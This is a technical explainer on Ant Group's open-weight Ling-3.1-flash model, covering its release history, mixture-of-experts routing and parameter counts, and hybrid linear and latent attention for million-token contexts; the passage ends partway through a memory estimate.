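# Ling-3.1-flash, Ant Group's open-weight language model with 560 billion parameters

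## What did Ant Group release?

Ling-3.1-flash is a large language model from Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay. On 15 October 2026, Ant published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable servers can download and run it. The model has about 560 billion parameters, uses about 25 billion of them for any one piece of text, and can take in up to one million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026).

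A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of one. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. Training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Nearly everything the model can do, including its use of grammar and its recall of facts about chemistry, comes from these parameters rather than from rules or facts written in by hand, so publishing them amounts to publishing the model.

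Ling-3.1-flash has 560 billion parameters, of which 25 billion, about 4.5 per cent, are active for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The total number of parameters is a rough guide to how much the model can store and how much memory a server needs to hold it. The amount of arithmetic per token depends more on the number of active parameters.

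Ling-3.1-flash has a context window of one million tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the user's instructions, any documents, the results of web searches or program runs, and whatever text the model has produced so far. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or several long novels. If a project outgrows the window, a person or another program has to decide what to cut or summarise.

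Until 15 October, people could use Ling-3.1-flash only as an online service, by sending text to a provider's servers and getting text back. With the weights, an organisation can run the model on its own machines, keep its documents there, and train the model further on its own material. It can also keep a copy that Ant cannot change or switch off. Ant released the weights under the MIT licence, which is short and permissive. Most headlines loosely called the step "open-sourcing". Open weights are parameters that anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and the code that produced them. TechNode used "open-sources" in its headline and then wrote, more exactly, that Ant had released the weights.

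*Ling-3.1-flash*, inclusionAI's model card (the documentation page that comes with the download), describes the model as a "native hybrid reasoning model". A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Each step can build on the ones before it, which helps with problems that can't be solved in one go. Reasoning tokens take time and money, just as answer tokens do. A hybrid model can answer with or without a chain of thought.

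How this works is clearer for the predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash, which has a thinking and a non-thinking mode, according to *Ling 3.0 Flash is now available on AI Gateway* by Vercel, a cloud company that sells access to many firms' models. Thinking is on by default, and the model does more of it for harder tasks. Vercel advises customers who send many simple requests to check their output token limits, because the model keeps using tokens on reasoning unless they turn thinking off. Ling-3.1-flash probably works similarly, since Ant uses the same term for both.

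### Ant Group and the Ling family

Ant Group is based in Hangzhou and is an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Most people in China know it through Alipay. In a summer press release, Ant Group (2026) said that Alipay connects over a billion users to more than 10,000 types of consumer services. Ant could therefore also be a very large user of the models it supplies.

Ant Group publishes those models under the name inclusionAI. LLM Reference's *Ling 3.0 Flash*, an entry in an online directory of models, describes inclusionAI as Ant's research lab for artificial general intelligence, founded in 2023. The year may be wrong, since a directory is a weak source for a company's history. Chinese reports mostly use the name 蚂蚁百灵 ("Ant Bailing"), after the team that builds the models. Bailing is the Chinese word for a lark, and Ling is its second syllable. In reports about this model, Ant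 Group, inclusionAI and Bailing all refer to the same developer.

Ant released the first Ling models, Ling-Lite and the 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus, in March 2025, according to TMTPost's *Ant Group Unveils World’s Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model*. Ling-1T, the model in that headline, followed later in 2025. It had a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active per token, and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Ling-1T answered without first writing out a chain of thought. Ant kept written reasoning for a parallel line called Ring, but the hybrid models have since made separate lines unnecessary.

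In April 2026 Ant released Ling-2.6-flash, which has 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active, as CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026) reported on 29 April. The next day Ant released the weights of its flagship, Ling-2.6-1T, which has a trillion parameters. Ling-3.0-flash followed in July with 124 billion parameters, and in September Ant added Ling-3.0-flash-VL, a version that accepts images and video as well as text. It was the first model in the family built for such input from the start, according to 杨 (2026) in *蚂蚁百灵系列首个原生多模态模型 Ling-3.0-flash-VL 发布开源*, published by the Chinese news site DoNews.

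The table sets the flash models beside Ling-1T. The last column is simple division.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-1T | 2025 | 1 trillion | about 50 billion | 5% |
| Ling-2.6-flash | 29 April 2026 | 104 billion | 7.4 billion | 7.1% |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 7 August 2026 | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.1% |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | 9 September 2026 | 124 billion | 5.5 billion | 4.4% |
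| Ling-3.1-flash | 15 October 2026 | about 560 billion | about 25 billion | 4.5% |

Despite the small change in version number, Ling-3.1-flash has about 4.5 times as many parameters as Ling-3.0-flash and nearly five times as many active ones, so it needs far more memory to store and far more computation to process each token. The share of parameters that are active is almost unchanged.

### What "flash" used to mean

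In April, "flash" meant the small, cheap tier of Ant Group's Ling models. Ling-2.6-flash had about a tenth of the parameters of the flagship, Ling-2.6-1T, and Ant Group charged 10 US cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-1T model, focusing on token efficiency and real-world tasks* (2026) also contrasted the trillion-parameter flagship with a flash model that had very low operating costs.

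Ant intended it for use in agents. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. A job of fifty such steps can use many tokens. Ant's developers argued in the model card for *Ling-2.6-flash* that this token use had become a main barrier to using agents, and they questioned whether everyday agent work needed long written reasoning. Three months later, Ant Group (2026) still promoted Ling-3.0-flash in similar terms, as a fast component for agents that balances ability against cost.

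Ling-3.1-flash has 560 billion parameters, more than half as many as the trillion-parameter models, and uses about half as many per token as Ling-1T. Earlier flash models could run on modest hardware, but this one may not.

Any case for keeping the name would have to rest on the model's speed and price relative to its ability. Ant's slogan for this version is 智效比, roughly "intelligence-to-efficiency ratio". The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) explains this as the computing power, time and money a model takes to finish a given task, in *让AI造城市，一口气干活十几个小时，蚂蚁百灵Ling-3.1-flash把AI带进真实工作流* (2026). Synced also cites a price of about 19 US cents per million tokens from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That price is an average over different kinds of tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the April price list, but it suggests that the model is still cheap to use through an online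 service despite its size.

### From free trial to published weights

Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash on 30 September 2026 as an online service, free for two weeks. During the trial, it capped the context at 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the million tokens the model's design allows, and promised to enable the larger window and release the weights afterwards, as TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026) reported on the day. The cap matches the full window of Ling-3.0-flash. Early reviewers who used the free trial could not have tested the million-token window.

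Ant Group released the weights on 15 October, fifteen days after the launch and roughly as promised. 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news company Phoenix, confirmed the date the next morning in *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026).

Ant had followed nearly the same timetable with Ling-3.0-flash in the summer. *Ling 3.0 Flash*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, dates that model's release to 23 July. According to DoNews' *蚂蚁集团开源百灵新模型Ling-3.0-flash* (2026), Ant offered free access until 3 August and published the weights on 7 August. The gap between the release and the weights was again fifteen days. In the spring, Ant first put Ling-2.6-flash on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, under the codename "Elephant Alpha" and without naming the developer. Ant says people were soon putting around 100 billion tokens a day through the model. Ant then identified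 itself as the developer, opened a week's free trial, and later published the weights.

A free period of this kind gives Ant a stretch of real use to learn from, and some publicity, before outsiders can run the model for themselves. For anyone deciding whether to build on a Ling model, the practical point is that the weights have tended to follow the online launch by about two weeks. (Ling-3.0-flash-VL is an exception, since Ant announced it and published it on the same day.)

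Ant released Ling-3.2-flash on 5 November, three weeks after publishing the weights of Ling-3.1-flash. The new model has the same total size but also accepts images and video (TechNode, *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context*, 2026).

### What is in the download

Ant put the weights on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing AI models. The model card there also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, and to OpenRouter, where people can pay to use the model online instead of running it themselves. Hugging Face lists the model under text generation. The files are in a standard format called Safetensors, with parameters stored in FP8, a number format that uses 8 bits per parameter. The page also has the tag "custom_code", which marks models that come with their own loading code. An organisation with strict security rules may want to read that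 code before running it.

Running the model requires an inference framework, a program that loads the parameters onto the processors, receives requests and returns the generated text. inclusionAI gives instructions for two widely used frameworks, SGLang and vLLM, and recommends SGLang. The model card also includes evaluation results and a summary of the training content.

Ant also announced improvements that day to how the model runs. Its engineers had developed a way of storing the weights that takes up a little over half the memory, and a method for splitting very long inputs across several processors. They had also improved the model's support for JSON Schema, 凤凰网科技 reported. JSON Schema is a standard way of describing which fields a message between programs must contain and what type each one is. This matters to companies that want to connect the model to their existing software, because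 a booking system that expects a date and a customer number as separate fields can't use a paragraph containing both.

### The uses Ant names

According to *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* (杨, 2026), another DoNews report, the release was meant to let teams test the model's abilities and running costs on their own tasks and machines, then build it into their work. Since the launch, Ant had presented the model as a tool for office work, medical communication and software development. inclusionAI adds search and general-purpose agents, and mentions improvements in finance and materials science. For design work, 杨 lists marketing pages, screens for business software and mobile apps, editable vector graphics, interactive 3D prototypes and small browser games.

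The list shows what Ant hopes to sell, and perhaps what it trained the model to do, but not how well the model does it. The article by 机器之心 gives two concrete examples of the intended kind of work.

The first is Ant's own demonstration, in which Ling-3.1-flash rewrote an image-processing library from C, an old and fast programming language, into Rust, a newer one that rules out many memory errors. Other programs had to be able to call the new library exactly as before, its output had to match the old library's pixel for pixel, and the code had to use parallel processing. The model worked for about 20 hours, passed all 30 checks, and produced a library that ran about eight times as fast. This is a substantial piece of engineering, and 20 hours is a long time for a model to stay on one task. But Ant picked the example, so it doesn't show how many similar attempts fail.

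Synced's editors ran the other test themselves. They asked the model for AI news from the past 24 hours that was worth covering, with a summary, publication time, original source and reason for choosing each story. The platform supplied the search tool, and the model chose and ranked eight stories. The editors were pleased that its top three were all among the material they had gathered themselves that day. But this was a single run, and the three stories were about Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, companies whose news an AI news desk would be unlikely to miss.

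## How does the model use only 25 billion of its 560 billion parameters at a time?

Nearly all of Ling-3.1-flash's parameters are in the experts, the parallel sub-networks of its mixture-of-experts design. The model picks a new set of experts for every token in every layer, so it can use almost all of its parameters over a long text.

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it a little. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of the feed-forward network's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that one large network with many small ones and a router that picks which of them each token uses.

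The router and the experts are trained together, and the resulting division of work among the experts is often hard to describe. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns them subjects such as chemistry or French.

### One token in one layer

Suppose a layer has $N$ routed experts and uses $K$ of them for each token. Call the token's vector $x$. The router has a vector of learned numbers, $w_i$, for each expert $i$, and uses it to compute a score:

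$$s_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The product $w_i \cdot x$ is a single number, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. (Some models use the softmax function instead, which makes the scores of all the experts add up to 1.)

The router keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $T$. It then rescales their scores into weights that add up to 1:

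$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}$$

Each expert in $T$ processes $x$. The layer multiplies each result by its weight, sums them, and adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router picks:

$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Finally the layer adds $y$ to $x$ and passes the sum on to the next layer, where a different router makes a new choice.

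For example, suppose four experts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the router keeps two. The first two stay, with weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The other two don't appear in the sum, so the layer saves computation by not running them.

The shared expert does the processing that all tokens need. Without it, many routed experts might each have to learn the same common patterns, which would waste parameters.

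Developers combine shared and routed experts in different ways. Marin 535B-A23B, an open model close to Ling-3.1-flash in size, has two shared experts per layer and routing weights that add up to 2.5 instead of 1 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The larger sum gives the routed experts more influence relative to the shared ones. In another model, Inkling, the router also scores the shared experts and normalises both groups' weights together, according to LMSYS (2026), an organisation that works on the SGLang framework.

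### Counting the parameters

The layer sizes of Ling-3.0-flash are enough to calculate where its parameters are. According to its model card, Ling-3.1-flash builds on that model and improves its architecture, so the numbers below illustrate the calculation but are not the dimensions of Ling-3.1-flash.

Ling-3.0-flash has 42 layers. Two have an ordinary dense feed-forward network, and the other 40 have experts. Each of those 40 layers has one shared expert and 512 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token. A token's vector has 2,560 numbers (the hidden size), and the vector inside each expert has 768 (the expert size).

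An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 2,560 numbers into 768. The expert passes one of these results through a curved function and multiplies the two together, number by number. The third matrix turns the product back into 2,560 numbers. One expert therefore has

$$3 \times 2{,}560 \times 768 \approx 5.9 \text{ million parameters.}$$

The model has 512 routed experts in each of 40 layers, for a total of 20,480 routed experts with about 121 billion parameters. Each token uses 9 experts per layer, including the shared one. That makes 360 experts in all, with about 2.1 billion parameters.

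The same method works for most of the rest of the model. The table is based on the assumptions that the shared expert is as large as a routed one and that the model uses separate matrices to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The model's vocabulary has 157,184 tokens. The attention figure is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from the 124.4 billion total on vLLM's page for Ling-3.0-flash.

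| Part of Ling-3.0-flash | Parameters in total | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 120.8 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Two dense feed-forward networks | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Routers | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Input table | 0.4 billion | one row |
| Output table | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Attention and small parts (remainder) | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
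| Sum | 124.4 billion | 5.1 billion |

The last column adds up to Ant's published figure for active parameters. vLLM lists 5.5 billion for the same model, probably because of the input table. The two figures differ by 0.4 billion, which is the size of that table, and some people leave it out of the count because a token needs only one row of it.

Routed experts hold 97 per cent of the parameters in Ling-3.0-flash but make up only 37 per cent of the active ones. Attention is now the largest part of the computation. If Ant halved the number of chosen experts again, to 4 out of 512, it would reduce the active parameters by less than a fifth.

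Ling-3.1-flash probably has a similar split. Ant shrank its weights from about 534 GB to 292 GB by storing the routed experts in a more compact number format, 凤凰网科技 reported. That format, MXFP4, takes about 4.25 bits per parameter, where FP8 takes 8. A saving of 242 GB then implies roughly 550 billion parameters in routed experts. (This counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. With the smaller decimal gigabyte, 560 billion 8-bit parameters would not fit into 534 GB.)

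The best total to compare this with is 572 billion parameters, from the Hugging Face page for inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash*, a medical model built on Ling-3.1-flash. The 12 billion beyond the official 560 billion are probably an extra layer for drafting tokens ahead, since Ling-3.0-flash has one too. On these numbers, routed experts make up about 97 per cent of Ling-3.1-flash too, and everything else is about 18 billion parameters.

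This also suggests what fraction of its routed experts the model uses for each token. If it were 1 in 64, as in Ling-3.0-flash, those experts would have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Adding the other 18 billion gives 26 or 27 billion, close to the published 25 billion. At 1 in 32, the sum would be about 35 billion. The 18 billion could be off by a few billion because it is a small difference between two large numbers, but 1 in 64 still fits much better than 1 in 32.

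### What this saves, and what it doesn't

Sparsity, which means using only a small part of a model for each token, reduces the amount of arithmetic. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Ling-3.1-flash therefore needs about 50 billion operations per token, plus some for attention that depend on the length of the text. A dense model with 560 billion parameters would need about 1.1 trillion, or 22 times as many.

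The saving applies in training too. Wojdyla (2026) points out in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a mixture of experts on more text than a dense model of the same total size. Wojdyla adds that the real gain is smaller than you would expect from the number of operations, because processors also spend time exchanging data and handling partly empty batches.

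Although the model uses only 25 billion parameters at a time, a server has to keep all 560 billion in memory. The router in each layer picks experts only when a token reaches that layer, so the server can't load just the ones it needs in advance, and loading them from disk on demand would take far too long.

*Ling-3.0-flash: More Useful Work per Token* (2026), a post on Ant's developer site, claims that the number of active parameters maps directly to serving cost, speed and capacity. That is true of the arithmetic, but a server also spends time moving parameters from memory to the parts of the processor that do the calculations. If it handles one token at a time, it has to move only the experts chosen for that token. But servers normally process many users' tokens together, and different tokens need different experts, so the server has to move more parameters than a single token uses.

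Suppose that 64 tokens go through a layer of Ling-3.0-flash at once, and each picks 8 of the 512 experts independently and with equal probability. They will use about 325 different experts, or 63 per cent. With 256 tokens, the share rises to 98 per cent. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model from memory at each step, even though each token uses little of it. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) calls this the "expert tax". In a dense model, all the tokens in a batch share the same weights, so adding one takes almost no extra time until the processor reaches its arithmetic limit. In a mixture of experts, each added token may need experts that the others didn't.

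Training takes much more memory than running a model, because the developer has to store several numbers for each parameter, including the direction of the next adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. Wojdyla puts this at 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, so Marin's 535 billion parameters need almost 8 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). One Nvidia B200, a current data-centre processor, has 185 gibibytes, so training the model takes more than 40 of them, not counting working space.

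Developers deal with this through expert parallelism. They place different experts on different processors and send each token's vector to the processors that hold its experts. This let the Marin team train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about 23 billion active in either case. In practice, the size of a sparse model depends a good deal on how well its developers can spread it over many machines. Ant faces the same problem with its model of 560 billion parameters.

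### Keeping the experts evenly used

Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to overuse a few experts. Early in training, some experts happen to be slightly better than others, so the router sends them more tokens. Training on those tokens improves them further, and the router then sends them even more. The other experts learn little but take up just as much memory.

Uneven use also slows down the hardware. If one processor holds a popular expert, the others have to wait for it. One remedy is to limit how many tokens each expert accepts and skip the excess. According to Wojdyla, this dropped 3.4 per cent of the token-to-expert assignments in Marin's main training run. A token that loses an assignment still goes through its other experts, but the layer processes it less than it should.

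The older way to balance the load is to add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of assignments that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average share of the router's total score that expert $i$ receives, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when the same experts have both high scores and many tokens, and it falls as the load evens out. The drawback is that training now has two competing aims. The imbalance stays if $\alpha$ is too low, but if it is too high, the router spreads tokens evenly by sending them to the wrong experts.

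The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized a newer method with its V3 model that mostly avoids this conflict. Each expert has an adjustable number, $b_i$, and the router picks the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$ rather than the highest $s_i$. After each training step, the software lowers $b_i$ a little for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The weights $g_i$ still come from the original scores, so $b_i$ affects which experts process a token but not how much weight each expert's output gets. Ant used this method, with sigmoid scores, in its Ling 2.0 models of 2025. Marin has a related technique called Quantile Balancing, which Dial lists among the model's more notable components.

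The experts are used evenly only on average, over a large amount of text. Marin processes 46.1 million tokens per training step and picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, so an evenly used expert handles about 960,000 tokens per step. On a single page of computer code or Italian, some experts may still handle far more tokens than others. They should, because there would be no point in having different experts if every kind of text used them all equally.

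Greater sparsity makes it harder to give every expert enough training text. An expert in Ling-3.0-flash trains on about 1 in 64 of the training tokens, half as many as it would at 1 in 32. An expert that gets much less than that may not get enough text to learn anything useful.

### Ant's scaling studies

Ant's researchers trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) to test how far a developer can use sparsity to save arithmetic. They varied the share of active experts, the size of the experts, the use of shared experts and the amount of computing, and looked for regular patterns in the results.

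Their main measure is efficiency leverage. It compares the computing that a dense model needs to reach a given level of performance with what a mixture of experts needs to reach the same level:

$$\text{efficiency leverage} = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

A leverage of 7 means that the mixture of experts gets there with a seventh of the computing.

The study found that leverage follows a power law in the share of active experts, so each halving of that share multiplies leverage by roughly the same factor. Leverage also follows a power law in the total computing budget, so sparsity helps more in larger training runs. Both findings are reasons to build very large, very sparse models.

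A developer can divide the same number of parameters into a few large experts or many small ones. Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. Picking 2 of 8 experts allows only 28 combinations, while picking 8 of 512 allows about 10¹⁷. But the benefit shrinks if the experts become too small, and the researchers found that a middle range of sizes worked best across their experiments. Shared experts made only a minor difference, which may be why Ant has stayed with one per layer.

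The researchers combined these patterns into one formula and used it to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. They trained it on a trillion tokens, alongside a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The two performed about equally well, but the sparse model used less than a seventh of the computation, as the formula predicted.

This is good evidence, since the researchers made the prediction before they trained the model. But the leverage applies only to computation. The sparse model had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model, so it needed nearly three times the memory. Ling-3.1-flash is also 32 times as large as the test model, which had 17.5 billion parameters, and the pattern could weaken at that size. To check this directly, Ant would have to train a dense model that performs as well as Ling-3.1-flash, which would be extremely expensive.

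Ant applied these results in Ling 2.0, the generation of models described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). The three main models ranged from 16 billion parameters to 1 trillion, in Ling-1T, and each activated 1 in 32 of its routed experts. Ant again reported up to seven times the efficiency of dense models.

### From 1 in 32 to 1 in 64

Ant made the next generation, Ling-2.6-flash, by converting a trained Ling 2.0 model and training it further, according to the card for *Ling-2.6-flash-base*. The conversion replaced the attention parts, but the model still picked 8 of 256 routed experts. Changing the number of experts in a trained model is awkward because the routers and experts have already adapted to each other.

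Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash from scratch, so it could also redesign the expert layers. It doubled the number of routed experts to 512 but kept the number used per token at 8, which reduced the active share to 1 in 64. It also cut the size of each expert from 12.6 million parameters in Ling-2.6-flash to 5.9 million. Each token uses about 3.5 billion expert parameters across the older model's 31 expert layers, compared with 2.1 billion in Ling-3.0-flash. Expert computation per token fell by about 40 per cent, while the model as a whole grew by a fifth.

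Other developers have also increased the number of experts per layer. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) describes growth from a handful to nearly 900. Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, had about 47 billion parameters and used 2 of 8 experts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 16 of 896 in almost every layer, according to SGLang.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Chosen | Share chosen | Shared experts |
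|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-flash | 104 billion / 7.4 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 in 32 | 1 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 7.9 billion / 1.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 in 16 | 1 |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 124 billion / 5.1 billion | 512 | 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion / 23 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 in 48 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1 in 56 | 2 |

Ling-3.0-flash is the sparsest model in the table by this measure, though not by a wide margin. Ant uses a different ratio for Ling-3.0-tiny, which picks 1 in 16 experts, according to vLLM's *Ling 3.0 tiny*. This makes sense for a model meant to run on a single processor, where memory is scarce and a large stock of mostly idle experts would waste it.

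Ant acknowledges in the post on its developer site that Ling-3.0-flash lost some breadth of knowledge, which it attributes to the sharp cut in active parameters and to the priority it gave to reasoning and agent work. The model's smaller total size may also have contributed, since it has only about an eighth as many parameters as Ant's trillion-parameter models and so less room to store facts. Ling-3.1-flash has far more parameters, both active and total, so it should have noticeably broader knowledge if the small size of Ling-3.0-flash was the problem.

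## How can it read up to a million tokens?

The experts process one token at a time, so they need the same amount of computation per token in a short email as in a long novel. Attention needs more per token as the text grows, because it connects each token to all the earlier ones. To offer a window of a million tokens, Ant had to slow that growth in computation. In Ling-3.0-flash, it used full attention in only 7 of the 42 layers. The other 35 use a kind of attention that needs less computation and has a memory that stays the same size however long the text gets. Ling-3.1-flash probably also mixes the two kinds, perhaps in different proportions.

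### Why long texts are expensive

In an attention layer, the model turns each token's vector into three shorter ones, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far and then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. For token number $t$, the result is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} \, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

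where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Take the sentence "The treaty that the two countries signed in 1990 has expired". When the model processes "expired", the word "treaty" may get a large weight, so information about the treaty flows into the vector for "expired". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate units called heads. Ling-3.0-flash has 32 heads per layer.

A text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head. That is 32 million for 8,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text 125 times as long needs more than 15,000 times as many comparisons.

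Memory is the other problem. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again for every new token. If all 42 layers of Ling-3.0-flash had ordinary attention, with 128 numbers in each key and value, each token would add 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per layer to the cache. At two bytes per number, that comes to 688 kilobytes per token across all layers, or 688 GB for a million tokens. The weights of the much larger Ling-3.1-flash take up only 534 GB in FP8. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a cache for their own text.

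### Kimi Delta Attention

The less compute-intensive kind of attention in Ling-3.0-flash is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It comes from *Kimi Linear* (2025), a paper by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

KDA is a form of linear attention. In its basic form, linear attention leaves out the exponential function in the formula above, so that each value's weight is $q_t \cdot k_i$. The model can then add up the products of keys and values in a single matrix $S$ as it reads, and multiply this matrix by each new query. It no longer needs the individual keys and values. The matrix has 128 × 128 numbers per head, however long the text is.

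The trouble with this simple version is that it only ever adds. If two tokens have similar keys, their values pile up on top of each other, and a query for one also brings back part of the other. KDA manages the memory more carefully, with this update for each token:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the memory before the update, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the new token's key and value. The model computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the token as well. The update has three steps:

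1. **Forget.** $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ multiplies each row of the memory by its own number between 0 and 1. A row with a number near 1 lasts a long time, while one with a low number fades quickly.
2. **Correct.** $(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ finds what the memory already holds under the new key and removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of it.
3. **Write.** $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ adds the new value under that key, with the same strength $\beta_t$.

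The effect is easiest to see by looking up the new key right after the update. If the key has length 1, the memory returns

$$S_t^\top k_t = (1 - \beta_t)\, v_{\text{old}} + \beta_t\, v_t$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is what it would have returned after the forgetting step alone. Suppose the old value was 5 and the new one is 9. With $\beta_t = 1$ the result is 9, and with $\beta_t = 0.5$ it is 7. Simple linear attention would give 14, which is neither the old value nor the new one. (Real values are lists of 128 numbers and rarely have such a tidy meaning.)

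"Delta" refers to the difference between the new value and the old one. Together, the "correct" and "write" steps are equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, on the error in recalling $v_t$ from $k_t$.

An earlier method called Gated DeltaNet has the same three steps as KDA, but it has one forgetting rate per head, while KDA has 128. Ant's previous generation of models used Lightning Attention, which fades old content at a fixed rate and has no correction step. According to Ant's developer site, KDA gives finer control over what to keep, let decay and write in each channel of the memory.

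However, this kind of memory has limited capacity, and its contents fade. A matrix whose keys have 128 numbers can hold at most 128 values without interference. All the KDA heads in Ling-3.0-flash together could hold about 143,000, far fewer than a million. A row with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.999 retains 37 per cent of its content after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. To retain half over a million tokens, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.9999993. KDA is therefore well suited to tracking the topic of a text or the current state of a task, but it can't be relied on to recall an invoice number that appeared once, 600,000 tokens ago.

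### Why some layers still have full attention

Ling-3.0-flash has a layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA) after every five KDA layers, for exact recall. MLA, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each token with all the earlier ones, like ordinary attention, but needs a much smaller cache.

Instead of storing a key and a value for every head, an MLA layer compresses the token's vector $x_t$ into one short record, $c_t$, which all the heads share. Each head has its own matrices for turning the record back into a key and a value:

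$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\, x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K\, c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V\, c_t$$

The server stores only $c_t$ and a small extra key that carries the token's position. Because $q \cdot (W_K c) = (W_K^\top q) \cdot c$, it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed records, without rebuilding the keys. In DeepSeek's models, the record has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, so the server stores 576 numbers per token, where ordinary attention with 32 heads would store 8,192.

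The compression loses some detail, but every token still has its own record, which later text can't overwrite. An MLA layer can therefore fetch the invoice number from any distance and add it to the current token's vector, where the KDA layers that follow can use it. Moonshot built its much larger Kimi K3 the same way. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the fixed-size memory of the KDA layers makes a million tokens practical, and that the periodic full-attention layers preserve exact recall.

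The Kimi team trained versions of a smaller model with different ratios of KDA layers to MLA layers, which use full attention, and got the best results with three to one. With seven to one, the model fitted its training text about equally well but predicted new text less well. Using full attention in every layer also gave worse results.

The team then compared larger models, with 48 billion parameters, on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding several facts hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens the hybrid scored 84.3 and a version with only MLA layers scored 81.3. This is surprising, because the hybrid has less access to the earlier text. The gap is small, and the inventors of the method ran the test, but the result suggests that replacing three-quarters of the full-attention layers needn't harm recall, at least at that length. It is weaker evidence for Ant's five-to-one ratio,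 which falls between the ratio that did best and the one that did worse.

### How much memory a million tokens takes

The memory needed for a text of $n$ tokens is easy to estimate. Each MLA layer stores one compressed record per token, and each KDA layer stores one matrix per head:

$$\text{memory} = n \times L_{\text{MLA}} \times r \times b \;+\; L_{\text{KDA}} \times h \times d^2 \times b'$$

$L_{\text{MLA}}$ and $L_{\text{KDA}}$ are the numbers of MLA and KDA layers, $r$ is the size of the compressed record, $h$ is the number of heads, $d$ is the size of a head's keys and values, and $b$ and $b'$ are the bytes per stored number.

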